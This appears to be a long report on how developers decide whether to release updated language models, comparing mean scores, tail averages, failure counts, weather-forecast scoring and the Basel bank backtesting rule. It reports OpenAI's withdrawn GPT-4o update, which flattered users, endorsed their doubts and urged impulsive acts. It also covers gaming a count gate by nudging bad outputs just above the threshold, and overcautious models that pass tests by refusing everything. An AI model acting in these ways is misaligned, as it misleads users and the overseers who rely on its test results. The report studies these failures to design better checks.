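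Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of three examples they picked afterwards, only one showed a clear accuracy gain, of 1.8 points. In the other two, switching back corrected no more answers than it made wrong.

Cases that used to pass can start failing even when the developer hasn't changed the language model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures these failures, called negative flips, after a change of retriever, the component that finds documents for a model to use. It cites 2012 research on search engines in which better average rankings came with worse results for some queries.

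### Why flips don't measure severity

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, higher accuracy on the same cases means fewer failures. A relative count gate that treated every wrong answer as a severe failure would therefore have released the new version in 29 of Sheng and Lu's 30 comparisons. Negative flips show that many of the remaining failures are new. They can't show the mean and the number of severe failures both rising, as in the 200-case example, because that requires graded scores.

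Counting flips also doesn't measure how bad the new answers are. Sheng and Lu give two examples from the update to Qwen 3. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old model chose the blue whale and the new one chose the howler monkey. When asked what a teacher's students pay in total, the old model gave the correct $7,425 and the new one gave $2,925. Each counts as one flip, though the second error would cost somebody $4,500 if it were made in an invoice.

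Perrett and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong benchmarks miss the errors that matter most in use. On a coding task, for example, deleting a company's live database scores the same as misspelling a command. One of their own right-or-wrong measures, whether a script's 95% uncertainty range contained the true effect for each dataset, has the same problem. The script with the largest typical error came close to the ideal of 95%, while nearly all the others fell short. It scored well because its ranges were 75 billion standard deviations wide on average, which made them very likely to contain the true effect.

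A developer can make flips more informative by counting only those that cross the finding threshold, as in the McNemar test on severe failures, and by recording how far each score falls.

### Rankings by win rate and by tail

Nitsure and colleagues compared ways of ranking 12 language models on 5,000 instructions. They used eight automatic measures to score how well each answer matched a reference answer. To combine the scores, they converted each one to its percentile among all the models' answers, then took the geometric mean. They ranked the models by stochastic dominance on this combined score and by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats its rivals. Flan-T5, an older Google model, came sixth by win rate but close to last by every other method.

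Zhou cites this work for the claim that tail-aware tests reveal risks the mean misses. But a mean win rate differs from a mean score because it counts wins regardless of their margin. In the 200-case example, the candidate beats the baseline on 180 cases, or 90%. If those gains were 0.1 points instead of 0.4, the candidate's win rate would still be 90%, but its mean score would be lower than the baseline's. Flan-T5's position shows that win rates can miss bad losses, which an ordinary mean might also have shown.

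Second-order dominance seldom holds completely, so Nitsure and colleagues rank models by how far they fall short of it. To compare two models, they add up the lowest-scoring fraction of each model's results and square the difference between the totals, repeating this for every fraction. A model's violation ratio is the share of all the squared differences that comes from fractions where the other model has the higher total. The model with the lower ratio ranks first. With more than two models, they average each model's ratios across its comparisons with the others.

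In the 200-case example, this method narrowly favours the candidate, whose violation ratio is 49% against 51% for the baseline. The first-order version squares the gaps between individual quantiles instead, and it clearly favours the baseline, whose ratio is 23% against 77% for the candidate, because ten drops of three points outweigh 180 gains of 0.4 once squared.

A ranking designed to be risk-aware can still lead a developer to release the example's candidate, because it includes gains in the middle and at the top of the distribution. A developer who wants to protect the worst tenth of cases needs a statistic that covers only those cases.

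Nitsure and colleagues checked their rankings against ChatGPT's scores for the same answers. Their method agreed fairly well with those scores (rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.75), while win rates agreed poorly. However, they used second-order dominance to turn ChatGPT's scores into a ranking, so the comparison favoured methods that also use dominance.

Their second experiment scored the toxicity of five models on about 20,000 prompts, with ten completions per prompt. On the full set, first-order and second-order dominance ranked the models in the same order, but the order changed with the grader's input. Falcon 40B came fourth when the grader scored only the completion, and second when it scored the prompt and completion together. One model did best on toxic prompts and another on harmless ones.

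### Testing for a difference in tail shape

Zhou looked for two models with the same mean and tail average but different tail indexes, which measure how quickly outputs become rarer as they get worse. Four open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts, and the Detoxify program scored the completions for toxicity. Zhou set the criteria for a positive result before these runs.

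Under the rules, two models count as matched only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between their means lies within a narrow band around zero, and the same is true for the averages of their worst tenths. This is stricter than finding no significant difference. There must also be enough scores beyond the threshold, the theoretical tail curve must fit them, and the estimated index must stay about the same at nearby thresholds. Even then, a difference in the index would count only if it were more than 0.10 and the two models' confidence intervals for the index didn't overlap.

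For indexes near zero, a standard test needs about 15.7/d² scores beyond the threshold from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d. Detecting a difference of 0.10 therefore takes about 1,570 such scores per model. Zhou's main threshold was the 95th percentile, so getting that many takes about 31,400 prompts. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 125,600 prompts.

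Zhou's pilot compared a single model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without noise added to its input, and had only 100 scores beyond the threshold. It found a difference of 0.28, which nearly disappeared with 30,000 prompts. By Zhou's formula, the pilot difference had a standard error of about 0.26, so chance could easily have produced it. The theoretical curve fitted the pilot data well, so checking the fit would not have revealed that the sample was too small.

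Zhou's other rules also excluded some false results. Detoxify's scores are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1, and the scores of very toxic texts bunch up just below it. The four models seemed to have heavy tails on these scores, with indexes of 0.9 to 1.2, but the curve fitted only one model. Converting the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, lowered the indexes to between −0.18 and 0 at the highest threshold. Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to differ by 0.139 at one of five thresholds, but this difference failed the stability rule because Qwen's estimate changed too much at the neighbouring thresholds.

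In the final comparison, only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B matched in both mean and tail average. Their indexes differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the confidence intervals overlapped. In simulations with a true difference of 0.10, Zhou's rules detected it only about 46% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that tail shape is hard to measure, but with only one matched pair of small models, it is weak evidence that language models don't differ in tail shape.

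The result is not evidence against counting severe failures or averaging the worst cases. Zhou recommends reporting the tail average alongside the mean and considers Nitsure and colleagues' approach the right choice for these toxicity scores because it doesn't need an estimate of tail shape.

In Zhou's pilot figures, the mean and the tail average also ranked the model's results at four noise levels in the same order. This was nearly inevitable, because most completions had almost no toxicity and the worst tenth supplied between 70% and 77% of the mean.

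### The worst of several attempts

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on health conversations and includes a worst-of-k score. The model answers each request k times, and the score averages the lowest result for each request. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower.

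The survey interprets this as a sign that good averages mask dangerous weaknesses. Some drop is expected, though, because the lowest of several scores can't exceed their average, and the drop grows as k increases. A drop of a third is large enough to worry a doctor, but it doesn't show that the worst-of-k score ranks models differently from the mean, since the ranking would stay the same if every model dropped by a third.

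Worst-of-k scoring can reverse a ranking, and the reversal may not help users. Suppose model A has an independent 90% chance of answering correctly on each attempt at any request. Model B always answers 80% of requests correctly and always gets the other 20% wrong. With five attempts per request, A's worst-of-five score is 0.59 and B's is 0.80, so B ranks first. But a user who asks once has a 10% chance of a wrong answer from A and a 20% chance from B.

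A worst-of-k score measures consistency more than risk per request. It suits a developer who expects many people to ask the same thing and can't accept a single bad answer.

Perrett and colleagues later ran a test with repeated attempts, but on only one task. Each of the 20 attempts produced a script, and some of the scripts would not run, so the worst attempts gave no result.

### Weather records

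Weather forecasting provides a test outside language, where forecasts can be checked against measurements instead of graded by a model. Physics-based models solve equations for the movement of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from a few decades of past weather. It was therefore unclear whether AI models could forecast events more extreme than any in those decades. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that AI models now match or beat leading physics-based systems on standard benchmarks. But several studies found that physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking events, so AI models looked clearly weaker in the tail despite their strong average performance.

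*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes much of the conflict to how researchers scored the forecasts. A 2026 weather study by Zhang and others had judged forecasts only when an extreme event occurred. This favours HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, because HRES forecasts records much more often than AI models do. When false alarms are penalized more heavily than misses, AI models generally score better. The paper concludes that all the models' forecasts contain similar information about coming extremes and differ mainly in calibration, meaning how well they match what happens.

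An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a day has a 10% chance of reaching 42°C and a 90% chance of reaching 34°C, and the local record is 40°C. The single forecast with the lowest average squared error is 34.8°C, so a model trained to minimize that error will never forecast a record on such days. Another model with the same information picks one of the two temperatures at random, with the correct odds. Its average squared error is twice as large, but it correctly forecasts a tenth of the records. AI weather models that issue a single forecast behave more like the first model, because training pushes their forecasts towards the mean or median of the possible outcomes.

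Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving a range of outcomes with probabilities. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared such forecasts for extreme heat over land worldwide. The AI models beat the European Centre's physics-based system in every region and at every lead time tested. They also missed fewer records, and weather station data supported the result. *Beyond the record* also found that AI models performed better on events beyond local records, for most of the variables and lead times it examined.

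*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) kept the single forecasts but used a score that corrects for differences in calibration. It compared three AI models with HRES on pressure, temperature, wind and rain. The ranking hardly changed as the threshold for an extreme event rose to record-breaking levels, and two of the AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings.

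The apparent conflict between average and tail performance thus mostly disappears when researchers compare probabilities or correct the calibration. It remains for anyone who relies on the raw single forecast, because an AI model that rarely forecasts a record gives them fewer warnings. A release gate should be based on the outputs users will receive, even if a correction could improve them.

Scoring only record-breaking days closely resembles testing a model's safety with only dangerous requests. A model that refuses everything would pass such a test. To catch this, the developer has to include harmless requests and count how many the model refuses.

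### When the mean and the tail agree

Before choosing a gate, a developer can check how much of the average shortfall comes from the worst cases. In Zhou's pilot, the worst tenth accounted for about three quarters of the mean toxicity, so the mean could not change much unless the tail did. In the 200-case example, the baseline falls 468 points short of a perfect total, and the worst tenth accounts for only 108 of those points, or 23%. The rest comes from ordinary answers that score 8 instead of 10, so an update can recover many of those points while making a few cases much worse.

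The mean and the tail also rank models the same way when one model is better across the whole range of outcomes, as the AI systems seem to be in most of the probabilistic weather comparisons. The two rankings are most likely to differ when scores are bounded, most lost points come from tolerable answers, and an update damages only a few cases. They can also differ when training rewards safe, middling outputs, as happened with single weather forecasts.

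None of these studies shows how often an update to a language model raises both its mean score and its number of severe failures. The flip studies didn't grade severity, and Nitsure et al. and Zhou mainly compared different models, not successive versions of the same model. To find out, researchers would have to run successive versions on the same open-ended requests, grade how bad each answer is, and report the mean score and the number of severe failures for every update.

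## Written gate rules in AI development and banking

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without knowing how often mean and tail results conflict, and some have published the rules they use. Most of these documents state what a gate requires but not how often it gives the wrong result. Banking has a more developed precedent, because since the 1990s supervisors have judged banks' risk models by counting the models' failures.

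### Rules in test tools

Circuit Breaker Labs offers an automated test of how well a model resists harmful requests. Each case gets a safety score from 0 to 1. The developer sets two limits. A case fails if it scores below the first, and the whole test fails if the share of failed cases is above the second. The first limit is a finding threshold, and the second works as an absolute count gate. The company calls 0.6 and 20% a common setting for production systems. In the 200-case example, a limit of 20% would allow 40 severe failures, so both versions would pass. The company also describes a setting that allows no failures, but warns that this can be too strict for most uses.

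When a case is a whole conversation, the tool uses the lowest score of any turn, so longer conversations fail more often. If each turn has an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold, a four-turn conversation fails 19% of the time.

Regtrace's *Quality Gates Deep-Dive* describes a tool that passes a test run only if the run meets four conditions. The average score must reach a minimum, and it must not fall too far below the baseline's average. The number of failed cases must stay within a limit, and only a few of the grader's verdicts can have low confidence. The sample settings require an average of at least 0.7 and allow no failed cases.

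Regtrace's limit on failed cases is meant to catch updates in which a few cases collapse while the average stays high. But its comparison with the baseline uses only the average, which rises in the 200-case example. The tool would pass the baseline and stop the candidate only if the developer had set the limit at a number from 4 to 13.

### Three gates from 2026

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) tested whether a system's gate would stop deliberately damaged versions of it. The system used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to send customer-support and IT requests to the right department. One altered prompt skewed the routing, and another left out key safety rules. Each version handled 60 customer-support requests and 60 IT requests.

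| Requests | Change to the prompt | Routing accuracy | Requests with no policy violation | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | skewed routing | 28% → 35% | 97% → 88% | failed |
| Customer support | safety rules removed | 28% → 35% | 97% → 0% | failed |
| IT | skewed routing | 38% → 37% | 93% → 92% | failed |
| IT | safety rules removed | 38% → 40% | 93% → 0% | failed |

Routing accuracy rose in three of the four comparisons, so a gate based on accuracy alone would have released the damaged version. But a version that breaks the rules on every request is easy to stop. The skewed IT version is a harder test, and it had only about one more violation than the baseline's four, a difference chance could easily produce. With the ordinary prompt, three samples of 200 IT requests had violation rates of 3.5%, 6% and 3.5%. Maiorano doesn't give the gate's thresholds or report how often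 it would fail an unchanged prompt, so the gate's perfect record may come partly from being too strict.

The same tables contain a more realistic example, in which Maiorano tested a rewritten prompt with firmer guidance on three samples of 200 requests of each type. Routing accuracy rose from 39.3% to 40.8% on IT requests and hardly changed on customer-support requests. Based on the published rates, policy violations rose from 26 to 75 in 600 IT requests and from 16 to 66 in 600 customer-support requests. Maiorano discusses the new prompt's speed and accuracy but not the increase in violations. In the IT result, average accuracy improved while the number of unacceptable outputs nearly tripled, though a policy violation isn't necessarily a severe failure, and only the prompt had changed, not the model.

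Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-1*, describes nine gates for a small Turkish chat model built for about $286. The gates test, for example, whether the model remembers the user's name after a long story and whether it refuses requests about chemical weapons. Teke added two of the gates after a hand test exposed failures that the existing gates did not measure. In a hand test, someone types questions as a user would and reads the replies.

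Some of Teke's gates had too few trials at first. They required 18 passes out of 18, so a model with a 98% chance of passing each trial would have failed the gate 30% of the time. Teke enlarged these gates to 90 and 200 trials. Three copies of the model, trained on identical data with different random seeds, failed the name test 3, 9 and 18 times out of 50. This variation makes it hard to compare training methods, but a developer deciding whether to release one finished copy can test that copy directly.

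Teke released a model that kept its correct answer in 16 of 36 trials when the user insisted on a wrong number. So at least some of these gates recorded a weakness without blocking the release.

Of the three papers, only *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* measures both kinds of error. Ren and Ahn's corrected gate had a false alarm rate of 4.5% and modest sensitivity, even for the behaviours it detected best. It reached an 80% chance of detection only when a behaviour's rate more than doubled, from a normal 1.1% to 2.6% for misuse of a reply template and from 1.6% to 3.7% for unprompted mentions of the company that operates the agent.

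### The Basel rule

The Basel Committee, an international forum of bank supervisors, published a count rule in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day, a bank's risk model forecasts a loss, called value-at-risk, that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions in the past 12 months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

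The Committee's rule has three zones. The table gives the chance of landing in each zone for an accurate model and for models whose limits fail two or three times as often as they should.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the capital multiplier of 3 | Accurate model (1% of days) | Twice the rate (2%) | Three times the rate (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | nothing | 89% | 44% | 13% |
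| Yellow | 5–9 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

These chances come from the error table reprinted in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, and the binomial formula gives the same results. The Committee starts the yellow zone at five exceptions, the first count for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. The false alarm rate is 10.8%, not 5%, because a bank with exactly five exceptions is already in the yellow zone.

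Any single limit would have forced the Committee to accept a large error of one kind or another. Rejecting every model with five or more exceptions would still pass 44% of models with twice the permitted exception rate. Raising the threshold to seven would cut false alarms to 1.4% but pass 76% of those models. The Committee therefore made its response depend on the strength of the evidence instead of setting a single limit.

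Supervisors respond mainly by raising the bank's capital requirement. They normally set it by multiplying the bank's risk measure by three, and the additions to the multiplier in the table raise the requirement by 13% to 33%. The Committee reasoned that five exceptions in 250 days suggest a limit that holds on 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses followed a normal distribution, the bank would have to raise its limit by about 14% to correct this, equivalent to adding roughly 0.40 to a multiplier of three.

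In the yellow zone, supervisors assume the increase applies unless the bank shows its model is sound. The bank must document and explain every exception. The Committee lists four kinds of explanation: basic errors in the model or its data, a lack of precision, bad luck or unusual markets, and trades made during the day, after the forecast. Basic errors should always lead to the increase, but a burst of market volatility need not. Supervisors may also consider the size of the losses, because a loss far beyond the limit is more worrying than one just over it.

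In the red zone the increase is automatic, with one narrow exemption for a sudden change in the markets. Ten exceptions caused by one such change would be weaker evidence against the model than ten separate failures. The calculation assumes that days are independent, just as a count gate's usual error rates assume that cases are independent.

The Committee also had to decide which losses to count. A day's actual result includes fees, which can hide a fault in the model, and trades made during the day, which can produce an exception even when the model is sound. In its 1996 text, the Committee urges banks to calculate both the actual result and the result if the previous evening's positions had stayed unchanged. A developer can similarly test a model alone or the whole product built around it.

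The version in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force from January 2022, keeps the same zone boundaries but calls the middle zone amber. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2, so the largest penalty is still an increase of a third. Banks must calculate both kinds of result and use the higher count. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by leaving out data.

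The rule for individual trading desks is much looser. A desk loses permission to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% limit in a year, or more than 30 to its 97.5% limit. According to the Committee's error table, a desk that exceeds its 99% limit on 5% of days, five times the intended rate, would still have 12 or fewer exceptions in a year about half the time.

Supervisors mostly apply the Basel rule to models already in use, although a bank must also supply a year of test results before they approve a model. The rule doesn't need a grader, because the loss and the forecast are both numbers. It also discourages excessive caution, because a bank that avoids exceptions by exaggerating its risks has to hold more capital. A count gate alone doesn't penalize a language model for refusing every request.

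### Expected shortfall and the surviving count

A bank's 99% value-at-risk is the loss at which its worst 1% of days begins, and it doesn't measure how bad those days get. If a bank sells insurance against a crash that happens on fewer than one day in 100, it earns a little on most days and its value-at-risk may not change, although a crash could ruin it.

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed basing capital on expected shortfall, the banking name for a tail average. *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) explains that value-at-risk fails to capture tail risk and that the old capital calculation gave banks an incentive to take on that risk. The Committee chose the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes and confirmed the change in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016). The two measures differ when extreme losses are more common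 than a normal distribution predicts, which is when capital matters most. If losses followed a normal distribution, the measures would be almost equal, at 2.34 standard deviations for expected shortfall and 2.33 for value-at-risk.

Supervisors still test the models by counting exceptions to value-at-risk, probably for the practical reason that each day either is or isn't an exception. Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018) point out that expected shortfall has no equivalent series of yes-or-no results. It is an average over many bad days, so no single loss can show the forecast was right or wrong. In *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*, the mathematician Paul Embrechts argues that the Committee should have kept value-at-risk for this reason.

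Acerbi and Szekely (2014) disagree in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*. They propose three tests of expected shortfall and find them more powerful than the Basel count, though most require banks to store more data. According to *Elicitability and Backtesting*, a scoring rule can't rank forecasts of expected shortfall on their own, but it can when each comes with a forecast of value-at-risk. The Committee's count is therefore convenient, but other tests are possible.

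This dispute isn't a reason to avoid tail averages in release gates. A bank forecasts its expected shortfall, and supervisors must check the forecast against later losses, but a developer with 200 graded scores just calculates the average of the worst 20. Developers can copy the banks' arrangement by using a count to decide whether a model passes and a tail average to judge how serious its failures are.

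### Building a gate for the 200-case example

A developer can combine parts of these rules into one gate. The limits below are illustrative, and real limits would depend on how much harm a failure does and on trial runs of the baseline.

The developer first freezes everything except the model, including the cases, the grader and its instructions, the finding threshold, the number of runs and how much of each output the grader reads. To save money, Ren and Ahn at first showed their graders only the beginning and end of long answers, typically about 6% of a long report. Of 20 reports graded this way, 18 seemed free of contradictions, but only one did when the graders read the same reports in full. A missing output should count as a severe failure, so that crashes don't lower a candidate's count.

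Frozen cases can leak into training, as Teke found. An early version of the Turkish model refused or mishandled 4 of 18 harmless questions that only sounded dangerous. Teke added those exact questions to the training data, and the safety training used the same request template as the chemical-weapons gate. The next version passed all 64 trials on that gate, but only 34 with new wordings. It refused to explain how to make sarin, a nerve agent, when asked one way but answered when the request was reworded.

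The scores did not reveal this. Teke noticed it while reading transcripts, when one answer repeated the training text word for word. The fix was to write much more varied training examples, keep the gate's own wordings out of them, and run a script before each build to check that those wordings had stayed out. The released model then passed all 64 trials with wordings that were not in its training data. A larger developer can also hide the gate's cases from the people who train the model and regularly replace some of them, as long as it tests both versions of the model on the replacements.

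After freezing the cases, the developer runs each version five times and counts a case as a severe failure if at least three runs fail. Suppose one of the candidate's ten new severe failures appears in only one run of five. It drops out of the count, leaving nine, but stays on the list for human review. A reader who doesn't know which version wrote which output then checks every flagged case and a sample of the others. Suppose the reader finds that the grader misjudged one good answer. The candidate now has eight new severe failures and the four old ones, for a total of 12, while the baseline still has four. The candidate's corrected mean is 7.88.

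Developers can also pass a count gate by raising the scores of bad outputs to just above the threshold. If they retrained the candidate until its eight new failures scored 4.1 instead of 2.0, the count would return to four, even though all eight would still score below the baseline's 5.0. Counting the cases below 5 as well would reveal the problem, because the candidate would have at least 12 and the baseline four. Having people read some of the outputs just above the threshold also helps.

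Some measures improve when a system gets worse. Ren and Ahn found that 79% of users came back within a week after a failure, compared with 60% otherwise. Many were probably returning to repeat the failed request. When Ren and Ahn excluded repeated requests, the return rate was no longer higher after a failure. A gate based on return rate would therefore have favoured a less reliable agent.

### Setting the limits

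The main limit is on the number of new severe failures minus the number repaired, found by comparing the two versions case by case. Like the Basel rule, it has three zones. If the difference is one or less, the developer releases the candidate, provided it meets the other limits. If the difference is five or more, the developer holds the candidate back. If it is two to four, the developer runs both versions on another 200 reserved cases and holds the candidate back if the combined difference for the two sets is five or more.

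This second test makes the gate much more accurate. Suppose a candidate adds severe failures on 2% of cases and repairs none, which doubles the baseline's rate. If those failures are stable from run to run, the gate stops the candidate about 86% of the time. It stops an unchanged model about 5% of the time when eight cases in each set of 200 fail half the time at random.

Subtracting repairs from new failures lets each repair fully offset one new failure. A developer whose customers have built products on the old version's behaviour may want a separate limit on new failures.

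Comparing each candidate only with its predecessor lets quality slip gradually. If every release adds one severe failure, each passes the comparison, but after ten releases the count has risen from 4 to 14. The baseline comparison that Regtrace presents as protection against slow decline works only if the developer doesn't replace the baseline at every release. An absolute cap is simpler. With a cap of eight severe failures in 200 cases, the gate would stop the fifth of those releases, which would have nine. A developer can also keep one old release as a permanent baseline.

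Some failures need a limit of zero. For example, a developer might block a release if the model gives a wrong drug dose in any test run. A class of failures with this limit has to be narrow. Maiorano describes policy compliance as a condition that a high score elsewhere can't offset, but the baseline in that study broke a policy on two of 60 customer-support requests and four of 60 IT requests, so the version already in use would have failed a limit of zero. The class also needs many test cases of its own, since passing a few dosing questions proves very little.

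Finally, a floor on the mean stops a candidate that avoids severe failures by refusing everything or by giving slightly worse answers throughout. If none of the example's severe failures is a wrong dose, the gate gives these results:

| Check | Limit | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New severe failures minus repairs | hold at 5 or more | 8 | hold |
| All severe failures | at most 8 | 12 | hold |
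| Wrong drug doses in any run | none | none | pass |
| Mean score | at most 0.1 below the baseline | 0.22 above | pass |

### Blocked improvements and overrides

Holding the candidate back makes users wait for better answers on 180 of the 200 cases, so someone should read the eight new failures straight away and sort them by cause, as banks do with exceptions. If all eight involve the same date format, one repair may be enough, and the next candidate can keep most of the gains. Unrelated mistakes suggest a broader problem with the update.

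An absolute cap can also block a release that reduces severe failures. If the baseline had 15 severe failures and a candidate had 10, a cap of 8 would reject the candidate and leave users with the worse version. The written rule should cover this case in advance. It could allow a release that clearly reduces severe failures and meets every other limit, and set a date by which the developer must meet the cap.

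A gate rule can allow a limited release when results are borderline. Under the Basel rule, banks in the yellow zone must hold more capital but can usually keep using their models. Similarly, a developer could release a borderline candidate to a small share of users while running the second test, provided that its possible failures are mild enough to risk.

A team eager to release will find reasons to waive the gate, some of them good. The Basel Committee limits waivers by putting the burden of proof on the bank and reserving red-zone exemptions for extraordinary circumstances. Its later rule lets a bank disregard an exception caused by a risk for which it already holds enough separate capital, but the bank must keep the evidence and notify its supervisor, who can object. Most AI developers have no such supervisor, but they can come closer to this arrangement by requiring a written reason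 before release and approval from someone outside the team.

The developer should also record how often the team overrides a hold. If the team overrides half of all holds regardless of merit, a gate that would stop 86% of candidates with a doubled failure rate stops only 43%.

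## Release decisions and incidents in deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT because it had done well in tests, although some experienced testers had doubts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In this case the doubts were a reason to hold back a model that had tested well, whereas teams usually override a gate to release a model that the tests would have stopped.

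### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

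Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and experts talked to the model at length. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. The automated results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

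None of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A gate on the number of severe failures would probably have missed it too, because it counts only answers to which the grader gives a low score. A grader that checks whether an answer is correct and helpful may give a flattering answer 8 out of 10.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting the problem because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Training and testing therefore probably shared a bias, so the change that caused the problem could also have improved the test result.

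OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. A developer who tests changes one at a time therefore still has to run the release gate on the finished model.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, but neither account says how many people used the faulty version or how many harmful replies they received. OpenAI also doesn't publish the test scores or the size of the A/B test. The incident is good evidence that favourable averages can miss a behaviour nobody measures. It is weaker evidence for counting severe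 failures, because the model may have become somewhat worse in many conversations rather than much worse in a few.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an indirect measurement or the testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It had previously used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let some volunteers try certain models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

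If testers can block a launch, it is unknown how often they would do so over a false alarm. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. Such cases are harder to remember than the one in which their unease proved right. A developer could measure the false alarm rate by having testers write down their objections before each launch and checking them a month later.

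### Faults that reached few requests

A model's outputs can also get worse without any change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that occurred between August and early September 2025 in the systems that run its Claude models.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

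The percentage of users affected was higher than the percentage of requests affected because each user sends many requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, a user who sends 45 has a 30% chance of at least one going wrong. But the errors were clustered. After one misrouted request, a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than average. Anthropic counts misrouted requests, not severe failures, and doesn't say how many of the answers were unusable.

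If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a 200-case test would contain only 1.6 misrouted requests on average. Even if each of those failed severely, a limit of four new severe failures would miss the fault 98% of the time. If each misrouted request lost five points, the mean score would fall by only 0.04 points. At a rate of 16%, about 32 cases would be affected, which is hard to miss. But the test would detect the fault only if its requests went through the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

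The second fault, from 25 August, made some servers occasionally favour words that rarely fit. A few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The third fault was a regression in the original software sense, which Anthropic's engineers had exposed by removing an old workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. It could make the system drop the most probable next word, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

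Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and it normally releases changes to a small group first. It says its tests missed the damage mainly because the scores were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding test that checks only whether the finished program works would give a full score to a model that wrote a line of nonsense and then deleted it. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read, so they had trouble reproducing what users reported.

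After the second fault, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters. A count works particularly well here because a program can detect Thai script in an English answer with very few errors. For most kinds of severe failure, the available graders are far less reliable.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 to three changes. One was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of tests had shown no regression. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

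The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases or the number of tests in the broader set. In Miller's example, reliably detecting a drop of three percentage points takes 969 cases. Looking through many tests for a drop also makes a false alarm more likely, but luck is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared for two models. Deleting a line from a prompt is a small change, so Anthropic could reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need to cancel a new model.

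Anthropic's tests did detect the drop in answer quality from another of the three changes. In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Internal tests had shown slightly less capable answers and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change in April. A larger test set would not have prevented this mistake, because Anthropic had measured the drop but misjudged how much users would mind.

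### GPT-5.1's known regressions

Developers often publish a system card describing a new model's safety tests when they release it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports several regressions in models the company released the same day.

GPT-5.1 Thinking showed what OpenAI calls "light regressions" from its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and forbidden sexual content. It also did worse on self-harm prompts that included images. The more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in every category of forbidden content, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). OpenAI said it was working on several of these problems.

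Whether GPT-5.1 Instant passes a relative gate depends on the baseline. It passes every category against the August version and fails four against the October version. A developer who can choose the baseline after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the model look good.

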